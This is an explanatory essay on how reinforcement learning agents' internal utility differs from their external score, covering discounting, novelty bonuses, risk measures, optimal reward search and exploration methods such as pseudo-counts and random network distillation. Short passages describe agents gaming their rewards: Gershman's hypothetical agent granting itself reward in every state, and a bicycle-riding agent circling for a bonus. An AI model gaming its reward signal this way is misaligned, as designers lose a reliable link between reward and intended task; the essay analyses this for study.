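# Novelty, discounting and risk sensitivity in the utility function of reinforcement learning agents

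## What a reinforcement learning agent maximises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. An agent, which may be a program, a robot or a model of an animal, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The field took its name and some of its founding ideas from the study of animal learning, and neuroscientists have since used its mathematics to describe the brain.

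Every reinforcement learning agent maximises some number, which we call its *internal utility* for convenience, though the term is not established. The agent's *external score* measures how well it does, either on a designer's test or, under natural selection, by its number of descendants. The two can differ, sometimes on purpose. A designer may add a reward for novelty, give less weight to distant rewards, or make the agent risk-averse. Each of these changes the internal utility without changing how the external score is measured.

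### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The *state* is the charge level of its battery, either high or low. At each step the robot picks an *action*. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if its battery is low, go back to base and recharge. It then receives a numerical *reward*, which is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

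The chapter leaves the other quantities as symbols, so this example uses convenient values. Searching brings two cans on average and waiting brings one. Searching with a high battery drains it to low half the time. Searching with a low battery ends in a rescue half the time, in which case the robot collects no cans and its rescuers recharge it. Going home to recharge also brings no cans.

Now put the robot on a low battery. If only the next reward counts, it should wait: waiting brings 1, recharging 0, and searching −0.5 on average. But a recharged robot can go back to searching, and the next reward misses that. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, usually with a discount:

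Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite (a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ)). Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it also encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from starting there and following a given policy. Because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after that, values obey a matching rule, the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low" and set γ to 0.9. Then:

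v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The solution is about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. Waiting one step on a low battery before returning to the policy would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 12.4, or about 12.2, so recharging is slightly better. If γ falls below 2/3 while the office, battery and rewards stay the same, the best policy on a low battery is to wait for cans forever.

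The robot's problem is a small *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. For each pair of s and a, these probabilities sum to 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

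Papers differ on whether the discount factor γ belongs to the problem or to the agent. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the components of the MDP, which makes it part of the problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a setting of the agent. Their simulated animals learned with γ = 0.99, while the fitness measure was the amount of food eaten over a lifetime, whatever the value of γ. Treating γ as part of the agent fits the split between internal utility and external score, since the same external score can be used to evaluate two agents with different discount factors.

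The usual objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which Murphy describes as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle from decision theory. Sutton and Barto go further with their reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The formalism cannot settle the question because it takes the reward as given. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concedes that this sidesteps utility theory, the study of how numbers relate to preferences, along with much of what psychologists call motivation.

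### Where the reward comes from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has an arrow marked "reward" running from the environment to the agent. This causes no problems for a program that plays a board game, but it is misleading for an animal, because the things an animal gets from its environment, such as peanuts, don't come with a numerical reward attached.

Singh and colleagues divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal, and the internal environment is everything inside the body except the component that learns from reward. The internal environment includes the critic, the mechanism that turns events into reward signals. Barto likewise says that the agent in the mathematics is only the part of an animal that handles reward-based learning, and that its "actions" can include releasing a hormone. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, anything the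 agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. Muscles, sense organs and the computation of reward are therefore outside the agent, even though they are inside the body. If the agent could set its reward at will, the reward would no longer define a task.

Singh and colleagues, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, use "reward" for the object or event, such as food, and "reward signal" for what the brain produces in response. The R in the equations above is the reward signal.

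The same salt solution can be rewarding or aversive depending on the state of a rat's body. Rats normally find a strong solution aversive, but they drink a lot of it when they are short of sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes this as a switch from aversive to appetitive. One way to model the switch is to define reward as a fall in some bodily need, as the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. The need, or "drive", grows with the distance between the body's present condition and its set point. If drive simply equals that distance, a rat that is 10 units short of sodium and takes in 4 lowers its drive from 10 to 6, for a reward of +4. A rat already at its set point that takes in the same 4 units raises its drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4.

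Brain recordings support the same conclusion, though less directly. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* reports that dopamine release changed quickly once animals were sated on one kind of reward, both when the reward arrived and when a cue signalled it. In this account, dopamine tracks the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it received, so the reward signal has to be inferred from the recordings.

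Barto recounts an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When tested after eating, they ran more slowly from the start, before they could have discovered that the food was now less rewarding. An agent that learned only from the rewards it received would have needed some less rewarding trials before slowing down. Internal state seems to affect behaviour directly as well as through the reward signal, so a model has to make that state available to the agent.

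Novelty depends on the animal's internal state even more clearly than the value of salt does, because a room is new only to an animal that has not been in it before. Barto calls this the "informational" side of the internal environment, as opposed to the "vegetative" side, which includes blood sugar and hydration. An agent rewarded for novelty needs some record of what it has already met, such as a count of visits, and that record has to be part of the state for the Markov property to hold.

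### Intrinsic is not the same as internal

If all of an animal's reward signals are internal, the word "internal" cannot distinguish curiosity from hunger. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, complain that researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning sometimes confuse "intrinsic" with "internal". They give the example of a child doing homework. If the child works to avoid punishment by the parents, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child works because good marks might lead to a dream job, the motivation is internal because nobody else is applying pressure, but still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. The motivation is intrinsic only if the child does the homework for fun.

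It is hard to tell whether a machine does something "for its own sake", and Oudeyer and Kaplan accept that a definition of intrinsic motivation based on this can be circular. They instead use the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, which they read as saying that a motivation is intrinsic when it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information means. A drive to find surprising situations is intrinsic by this definition, whatever the surprise is. Hunger is extrinsic even though it is internal, because a drive to find food or water depends on the thing being food or water.

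The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still follows the older usage, defining extrinsic reward as incentives that "arise from external sources" and relate directly to the task. The relation to the task is the useful part of this definition. An *extrinsic reward* is one that defines the task, such as food, money or points in a game. An *intrinsic reward* is one the agent computes from its own experience or knowledge, and a *novelty bonus* is an intrinsic reward that is larger for states the agent has rarely visited.

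Barto doubts that there is a sharp line in nature between extrinsic and intrinsic reward, and proposes a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour affects reproductive success. That seems right for animals, where deciding whether play or exploration is "the task" is partly a matter of judgement. The line is easier to find in an engineered agent, because the programmer usually writes the two rewards as separate terms.

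Value, unlike either kind of reward, is a prediction of future rewards that the agent learns during its life. A cue that reliably precedes food acquires value in this way, and so does a cue that reliably precedes something new. Singh and colleagues regard intrinsic reward as *primary*, meaning that it is built in from the start and is among the rewards that value predicts.

### A formula with three settings

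Novelty, discounting and risk can all go into one expression:

internal utility = ρ[ Σ γᵗ (extrinsic rewardₜ + β × intrinsic rewardₜ) ]

The sum in round brackets is common in work on exploration. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes it with the same β. The environment supplies the extrinsic reward, and the agent generates the intrinsic one. The outer part comes from work on risk. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) applies a risk measure ρ to a discounted total, but it totals costs instead of rewards, so it minimises the result.

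β sets how much novelty counts against the task. γ sets how fast a reward loses weight with delay. ρ turns the whole distribution of possible returns into a single number. The standard agent has β = 0 and ρ = the mean, with γ often a little below 1, and the formula then shrinks to the expected discounted return that the can-collecting robot maximised.

The robot example illustrates the effects of β and ρ. Suppose the run lasts a single step, so γ has no effect. Suppose also that an unvisited corridor holds 1.5 cans on average, a familiar one holds 2, and the intrinsic reward is 1 for a first visit and 0 otherwise. A robot that maximises the mean will enter the new corridor once β exceeds 0.5. To see the effect of risk, suppose instead that β is 0 and that searching the familiar corridor yields either four cans or none, with equal probability, while waiting always yields one. Searching has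 a mean of 2 and waiting a mean of 1, so a robot that maximises the mean searches. If ρ averages only the worse half of the outcomes, a case of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), searching is worth 0 and waiting is still worth 1, so the robot waits.

The effect of a given β depends on the size of the extrinsic rewards. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, tested values from 0 to 5 in a small grid of four rooms. At 5, the agent practically ignored the extrinsic reward until its novelty bonus had worn off. Designers can also shrink β on a schedule, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this option in its version of the sum.

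The three settings affect different parts of what the agent maximises. A novelty bonus changes the rewards and so, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* observes, modifies the original MDP. Discounting keeps the rewards the same but weights them by when they arrive. Risk sensitivity changes how the agent summarises uncertain returns, without altering the rewards or their timing.

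ρ applies to the total, including the bonus, because it is outside the sum. This hardly matters when ρ is the mean, since the mean of the total equals the mean of the extrinsic part plus the mean of the intrinsic part. CVaR is not additive in this way.

Some researchers apply the risk measure ρ at every step, to the reward still to come, rather than once to the whole sum. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies objectives of this type, which fit the step-by-step structure of the Bellman equation well. But according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), their values need not describe the lower tail of the total return, which is what people usually mean by risk.

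## Why an agent's own reward may differ from the score it is judged by

Natural selection scores an animal by its descendants, but the animal can't learn much from that score because most of it arrives too late. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that saying animals maximise reproductive fitness doesn't explain how they learn which behaviours raise it. Animals need earlier signals, such as the taste of food. The optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues treats the choice of those signals as a search problem.

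### A search over reward functions

The framework starts with a learning agent A and a set of environments that occur with probabilities P. The experimenter can give the agent any reward function r from a set R. When the agent lives out its life with that reward in an environment E, it produces a history h, the full record of what it observed and did. A fitness function F then gives the whole history one number, which is the external score. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner scores highest on average:

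r\* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with E drawn from P and h produced by A using r in E

The search for a reward function compares candidates across many agent lifetimes, so it can capture whatever stays the same from one environment to the next. Within each lifetime, the agent carries out a second search by learning the details of its current environment.

R must include the fitness-based reward, which directly rewards whatever raises the agent's fitness (for example, 1 for each child and 0 for everything else). The winner has the highest average score in R by definition, so its average over P can't be lower than that of the fitness-based reward, though it may still do worse in a particular environment. A real search estimates each average from a limited number of simulated lives, so luck can affect the choice. Whether some other reward does strictly better has to be tested, as Singh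 and colleagues did in two small simulated worlds.

### The boxes experiment

The first world is a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, which allows six layouts, and the layout stays fixed for an agent's lifetime. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat. When it opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. Any food inside escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and then holds food again. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats in its lifetime.

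The agent used *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state, with γ set to 0.99. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions, regardless of where the agent was.

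They ran the search under two conditions. In the "constant" condition a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain any fitness until step 10,000. These were the winning rewards:

| Agent | Boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
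| Satiated | one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A fitness-based reward can depend only on whether the agent is satiated or hungry. The best such reward was 0.7 for satiated and −0.005 for hungry in the constant condition, and 0.5 and −0.01 in the step condition. In both conditions, the best reward overall led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based reward.

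In the constant condition, the winning reward function gives a hungry agent a positive reward when a box is half-open. In the step condition, the reward for a half-open box is −0.01, but the reward in every other hungry state is −0.05. This difference still encourages the agent to open boxes, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

The step condition shows most clearly why this helps. During the foodless half, an agent with the fitness-based reward is always hungry and receives −0.01 whatever it does. All its estimates therefore approach −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so they don't favour going to the boxes. An agent with the winning reward gets 0.04 more whenever it opens a box. It learns the way to both boxes and keeps opening them, so when the food arrives it only has to start eating.

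Knowing that food was coming would hardly have helped the fitness-based agent. With γ at 0.99, a meal 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent would have had almost no reason to prepare until shortly beforehand. The fitness function does not discount, so it counts that meal in full. The reward for opening boxes gives the agent an immediate reason to practise, even though discounting makes the later meals almost worthless to it.

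Agents with the winning reward also ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box. Running between them is usually quicker than waiting, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk takes fewer. Agents with some of the losing reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't always stop to eat.

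The agent's initial estimates complicate the comparison. They were all close to 0, so a small penalty for hunger made any action the agent had tried look slightly worse than the ones it hadn't, and it explored more. Fitness-based rewards that gave hunger exactly 0 lacked this effect and did much worse than the winner. But the best fitness-based reward did include the penalty and still lost, so the extra exploration can't fully explain the winner's advantage.

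### The foraging experiment

The second world is a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's square. Once the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

This agent learned a model of its world and planned with it, again with γ = 0.99. The model treated the current observation as the full state, so it had no record of which corridors the agent had already checked. The search covered rewards of the form

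β_F × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. Unlike a bonus based on the total number of visits, it recovers when the agent stays away, so it never wears off for good.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Mean worms per life |
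|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent that was rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent that moved at random. After its first meal, its model predicted food where it had just eaten, so it kept going back there, but the new worm was always in a different corridor. The best reward gave the recency term nearly seven times the weight of eating, although fitness depended only on eating. This reward made the agent check the corridors in turn, even though its model was still wrong.

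### What an unlimited planner would gain

One of the two agents had too short a lifetime to finish learning, and the other had no memory of where it had looked. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such limits are the reason to give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's.

One way to test the claim is to imagine a designer who can choose any rule for turning an agent's history into actions, with no limit on computing power. The designer would pick the rule with the highest expected external score, and no reward function could lead to a better one. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that reward design gains nothing when the agent is unlimited, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) states this outright.

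Sorg and colleagues also tested this by varying only how many steps ahead the agent could plan. They used the corridor world again but let the agent see the worm. Reaching the farthest worm required a plan of eight steps. At depth 0 the agent didn't plan, so it acted randomly whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, the designer's reward produced the best behaviour and no other reward improved on it. A reward designed for the agent helped at the depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. This is good evidence for the claim because the world and the external score stayed the same throughout.

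"Unlimited" has to cover more than planning depth, though. The agent in the foraging experiment could already plan any number of steps ahead, but it lacked information about the past. In longer runs, the agent with the best designed reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be, and planned with that information, ate about 115. The designed reward made up much of the shortfall but not all of it.

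The best reward depended on the agent's limitation. When the agent couldn't see the worm, it needed a reward that kept it exploring. In another world, its sensor couldn't distinguish two squares inside a dark room, so its model of the room was wrong. The best reward there strongly penalised the agent for entering places where its model predicted badly, and added a very small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. The agent learned to walk around the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, nearly as many as the best possible agent that avoids the room. With the designer's own reward, it ate 14.

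These rewards didn't need especially precise weights. When Sorg and colleagues rounded the three weights and used them in both the dark room and a second world, where a fan blew the agent off course, performance stayed close to the best in each. They call this result small and preliminary, and the two worlds do have a lot in common.

A mismatched discount factor can also limit an agent, even one that plans perfectly. With γ = 0.5, the can-collecting robot waits forever once its battery is low. Suppose the external score is the average number of cans collected per step. Waiting collects one can per step, whereas recharging and going back to searching would collect 4/3. An extra reward of 0.5 for recharging is enough to change the robot's policy. The robot was already maximizing its own discounted reward, and the extra reward corrects for the difference between that objective and the external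 score. The claim about unlimited agents therefore assumes that the agent and the external score add up rewards over time in the same way. However, setting γ to 1 isn't always an option. Sorg notes that Q-learning needs discounting to converge in many environments, and that discounting discourages an agent with a short planning horizon from putting off rewards until the end of its plan. Sorg regards such uses of γ as another way of designing an agent's goals.

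Economists had already made a similar argument about people. Samuelson and Swinkels, cited by Singh and colleagues, argued in 2006 that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best to value only its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if evolution also makes it value intermediate steps such as eating and having sex. Sorg repeats their example that people often stay afraid of a particular snake after being told it is harmless. This fear seems irrational, but people are poor at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal.

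### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

The best reward for a limited agent can even conflict with the score. In another of Sorg's experiments, a Q-learning agent was placed in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms was easy to learn. To eat a fish, the agent had to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it on the way. Learning to do this took about 12,000 steps.

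Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms attractive and penalised the agent for eating fish. An agent with a life of that length had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it, so it scored higher if its reward kept it away from fish. From 26,000 steps, the best reward made fish attractive and penalised worms so that they wouldn't distract the agent from learning to fish. With the designer's own values, shifted by whatever constant worked best, the agent didn't switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

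The best reward therefore depends not only on the designer's values but also on how long the agent lives and how it learns. When the agent took more random actions, fishing became harder to learn and the switch came at longer lifetimes. This makes good rewards difficult to write by hand. Sorg describes an attempt to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent received a small bonus for riding in the right direction and no penalty for riding in the wrong one, so it rode in circles. Singh and colleagues still endorse Sutton and Barto's advice that a reward should convey what the designer wants done rather than how to do it, at least for designers who work by intuition. They found their own rewards through an extensive search that evaluated every candidate by the external score.

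That search takes a lot of computation, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* argues that trying out reward functions exhaustively does not scale. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the search with a method that adjusts the reward a little at a time during the agent's life. Language models can now also propose candidate reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports rewards that beat the original ones on some control tasks, but the results varied so much that finding a good one took about ten runs. The paper's system, LEARN-Opt, also writes the measures it uses to choose between candidates, so the user no longer has to supply them.

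### Goals that the agent derives for itself

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) lets the agent choose what it is rewarded for. The agent picks a goal state, receives a reward of 1 when it is in that state and 0 otherwise, and learns to reach it in the usual way. A *subjective function* ranks the possible goals, and the ranking depends on the agent's own condition, including what it has learned so far. Ranking goals by value alone would work badly because the agent would keep choosing the nearest achievable goal.

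Gershman's proposal is to rank them by *expected prediction error*. Let V̂ be the agent's current estimate of value for the chosen goal. At each step the prediction error is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward in state sₜ. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated. Expected prediction error, U, is the expected discounted sum of these errors:

U(s) = 𝔼[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …], starting from s₀ = s

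Most of this sum cancels. δ₀ contains +γV̂(s₁) and γδ₁ contains −γV̂(s₁), and the same happens at every later step. The rewards are left over, and their expected discounted sum is the true value V(s), along with the very first estimate:

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

This "telescoping" requires V̂ to stay fixed while the errors add up, and to stay bounded so that the last term shrinks to nothing.

Suppose the agent's policy would earn a value of 0.8 for some goal but the agent estimates 0.3. The expected prediction error is 0.5, so the goal is attractive. Once the agent has learned the true value, the error is 0 and the goal is no longer attractive. The error is also 0 for a goal that the agent can't reach and doesn't expect to. If the agent overestimates a goal's value, the error is negative and the agent avoids that goal. The agent therefore favors goals that will go better than it expects, which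 tend to be neither too easy nor too hard.

Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function:

- It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals instead of cycling through a few.
- It should widen that range efficiently, by favouring goals the agent can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent already makes when it pursues a goal.
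- It should be hard to game by self-deception.
- It should not depend on awkward choices about what to include in the state, such as whether hunger belongs there.

In theory, expected prediction error does well on the first three criteria. Mastered goals lose their appeal, unachievable goals never have any, and many learning algorithms already calculate prediction errors. Gershman says it also meets the fifth criterion, but gives no comparable argument.

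Self-deception is the most serious worry about an agent that can choose its own rewards, because it could give every state a high reward and make no further effort. Suppose it gives itself a reward of 1 in every state, with γ = 0.99. Every state then has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Once the agent's estimates also reach 100, the expected prediction error is 0, so the constant reward is worth nothing to it. According to Gershman, deliberately learning slowly to stay surprised for longer doesn't help either, because it lowers the value the agent obtains.

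This protection is weaker than it sounds. If the estimates for the new reward start at 0, the expected prediction error starts at 100, so an agent could benefit for a while from each new self-deception. Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, so that an agent with nothing left to learn still prefers better outcomes to worse ones. Once the estimates are accurate, this mixture equals αV, so with α = 0.1 the agent that rewards itself everywhere would have a utility of 10 indefinitely. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to deceive themselves.

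The agent can't calculate V − V̂ directly, because if it knew V it would already have corrected V̂. It has to predict which goals will surprise it, and Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. The paper connects the idea to much evidence from psychology but doesn't include simulations like those of Singh and Sorg, so nobody has shown how well such an agent would do by an external score. Singh's and Sorg's searches discard any reward whose agents score badly. The only similar check in Gershman's proposal applies to animals, which don't survive long if they enjoy being eaten.

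## How novelty is turned into reward

Singh and Sorg found their reward functions by searching through many candidates. Researchers who want an agent to explore usually choose a formula for the intrinsic reward in advance instead, and add it, weighted by β, to the extrinsic reward. Some of these formulas measure *novelty*, which is how rarely the agent has visited a state. Others measure *surprise*, which is how far an observation differs from the agent's prediction.

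Novelty differs from surprise. After a thousand flips of a fair coin, neither face is novel, but the next flip is as hard to predict as the first. Conversely, a room is still novel the first time an agent enters it, even if the agent has seen it through a window and knows exactly what it will find inside. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that measuring novelty requires a model of how often states occur, while measuring surprise requires a model of what each action leads to.

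### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table of visit counts:

bonus = β/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, including the present visit. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This makes the bonus roughly proportional to how uncertain the agent still is about the state.

Suppose an agent can choose between a new option that gives no extrinsic reward and a familiar one that reliably gives 1 per step. If the novelty bonus on the nth visit is β/√n and β is 2, the new option's bonus over its first five visits is 2, 1.41, 1.15, 1.00 and 0.89. The bonus is larger than the familiar option's reward for three visits, equal to it on the fourth and smaller after that. In general, the two are equal at n = (β/r)², where r is the familiar option's reward, so the number of visits an agent makes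 to an option with no extrinsic reward grows with the square of β. If β were 20 and r were still 1, the two would be equal at visit 400.

The option is the same on the fifth visit as on the first, but its reward has fallen from 2 to 0.89. Because the reward depends on the agent's history, an agent that learns from past rewards will have an outdated estimate of the current one. If this agent valued the new option at the average of its past bonuses, that average would still be just above 1 after ten visits. The agent would go back an eleventh time, even though the bonus fell below 1 at the fifth visit. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) accept that exploration bonuses can't avoid changing over time, since whatever is new becomes familiar. They divide the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which at least keeps the scale steady.

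A bonus of β/n fades faster. With β at 2, it would already tie with the familiar option at the second visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon. The β/√n bonus has such a guarantee, at least when the agent can keep a separate count for every state.

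### Counting when nothing repeats

In a video game the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a *density model*, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ past sightings out of n̂ screens, the two probabilities would be

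ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. If the probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact picture is new. The agent's bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count.

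Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, rose with further crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts (1,285 sightings of the far side and about 140,000 of the start), so they are better for ranking positions by how often they were seen than for estimating the actual counts.

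### Prediction error in learned features

The usual formula for surprise is *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The agent trains a model to predict what will happen and receives more reward when the model assigned the outcome a lower probability. If the model's errors are Gaussian with fixed variance, this amounts to rewarding the squared prediction error.

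Predicting a whole image is a poor basis for curiosity. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in the wind. It will never predict every pixel correctly, so it will stay curious about leaves that have nothing to do with it. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* therefore predicts features instead of pixels, in three steps:

1. An encoder turns each observation s into a short list of numbers, φ(s).
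2. An inverse model receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action. Leaves don't help.
3. A forward model receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).

The reward is the forward model's error, with a scaling factor η:

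intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The curiosity module was tested in a 3D maze of nine rooms, built from the game *Doom*, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 for finding a vest. In the hardest version, the agent started about 350 steps from the vest by the shortest route. The same learning algorithm without curiosity never succeeded, and neither did a version of the module that predicted pixels. With the module, the agent achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since each method had three runs.

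### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to get novelty out of a prediction error. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce f's output on the observations that the agent meets. The bonus is the remaining error:

intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

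The output of f has no meaning in itself, but it is useful because f̂ will have learned to copy it on familiar observations and not yet on unfamiliar ones. The formula resembles the curiosity module's, but it involves no action or next state, so it measures novelty rather than surprise.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness, because the random network f always gives the same output for the same input. It also deals with the limits of the model, because the predictor f̂ can be designed to be able to represent f. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the random network needs careful initialisation and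 that the signal disappears as f̂ gets better at copying f everywhere.

### Information gain and learning progress

Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. The agent has a prior probability for each hypothesis h about its world, and updates it to a posterior probability after an observation. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

information gain = Σ posterior(h) × log₂[posterior(h)/prior(h)]

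Suppose an agent believes a box is equally likely to always hold food or always be empty. Opening the box shows which is true and gives an information-gain reward of log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Opening it again gives no reward, and neither does flipping a coin that the agent already knows is fair. A reward based on surprisal would be 1 bit for every flip.

Keeping a full set of beliefs about a complicated world takes too much computation, so in practice researchers approximate. Bellemare and colleagues use *prediction gain*, log ρ′ − log ρ, and prove that for a broad class of density models

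information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂

For the screen whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.03, the prediction gain is 0.41 (in natural logarithms) and 1/N̂ is 0.52. Kolter and Ng's result therefore implies that a bonus proportional to the immediate information gain fades too fast, but Orseau and colleagues showed that an agent that maximises the sum of its future information gains behaves optimally.

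*Learning progress* doesn't require the agent to maintain a full set of beliefs. It is the agent's error on a prediction before an update minus its error afterwards. If the agent's prediction error for a corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 and then 0.2. If its error for a screen of static stays at 0.8, it receives no reward.

Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* offers one that takes two networks. The first predicts the next observation and is updated at intervals. The second learns from a store of recent errors how wrong the previous version of the first network would be, on average, in a given situation. The reward is

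intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

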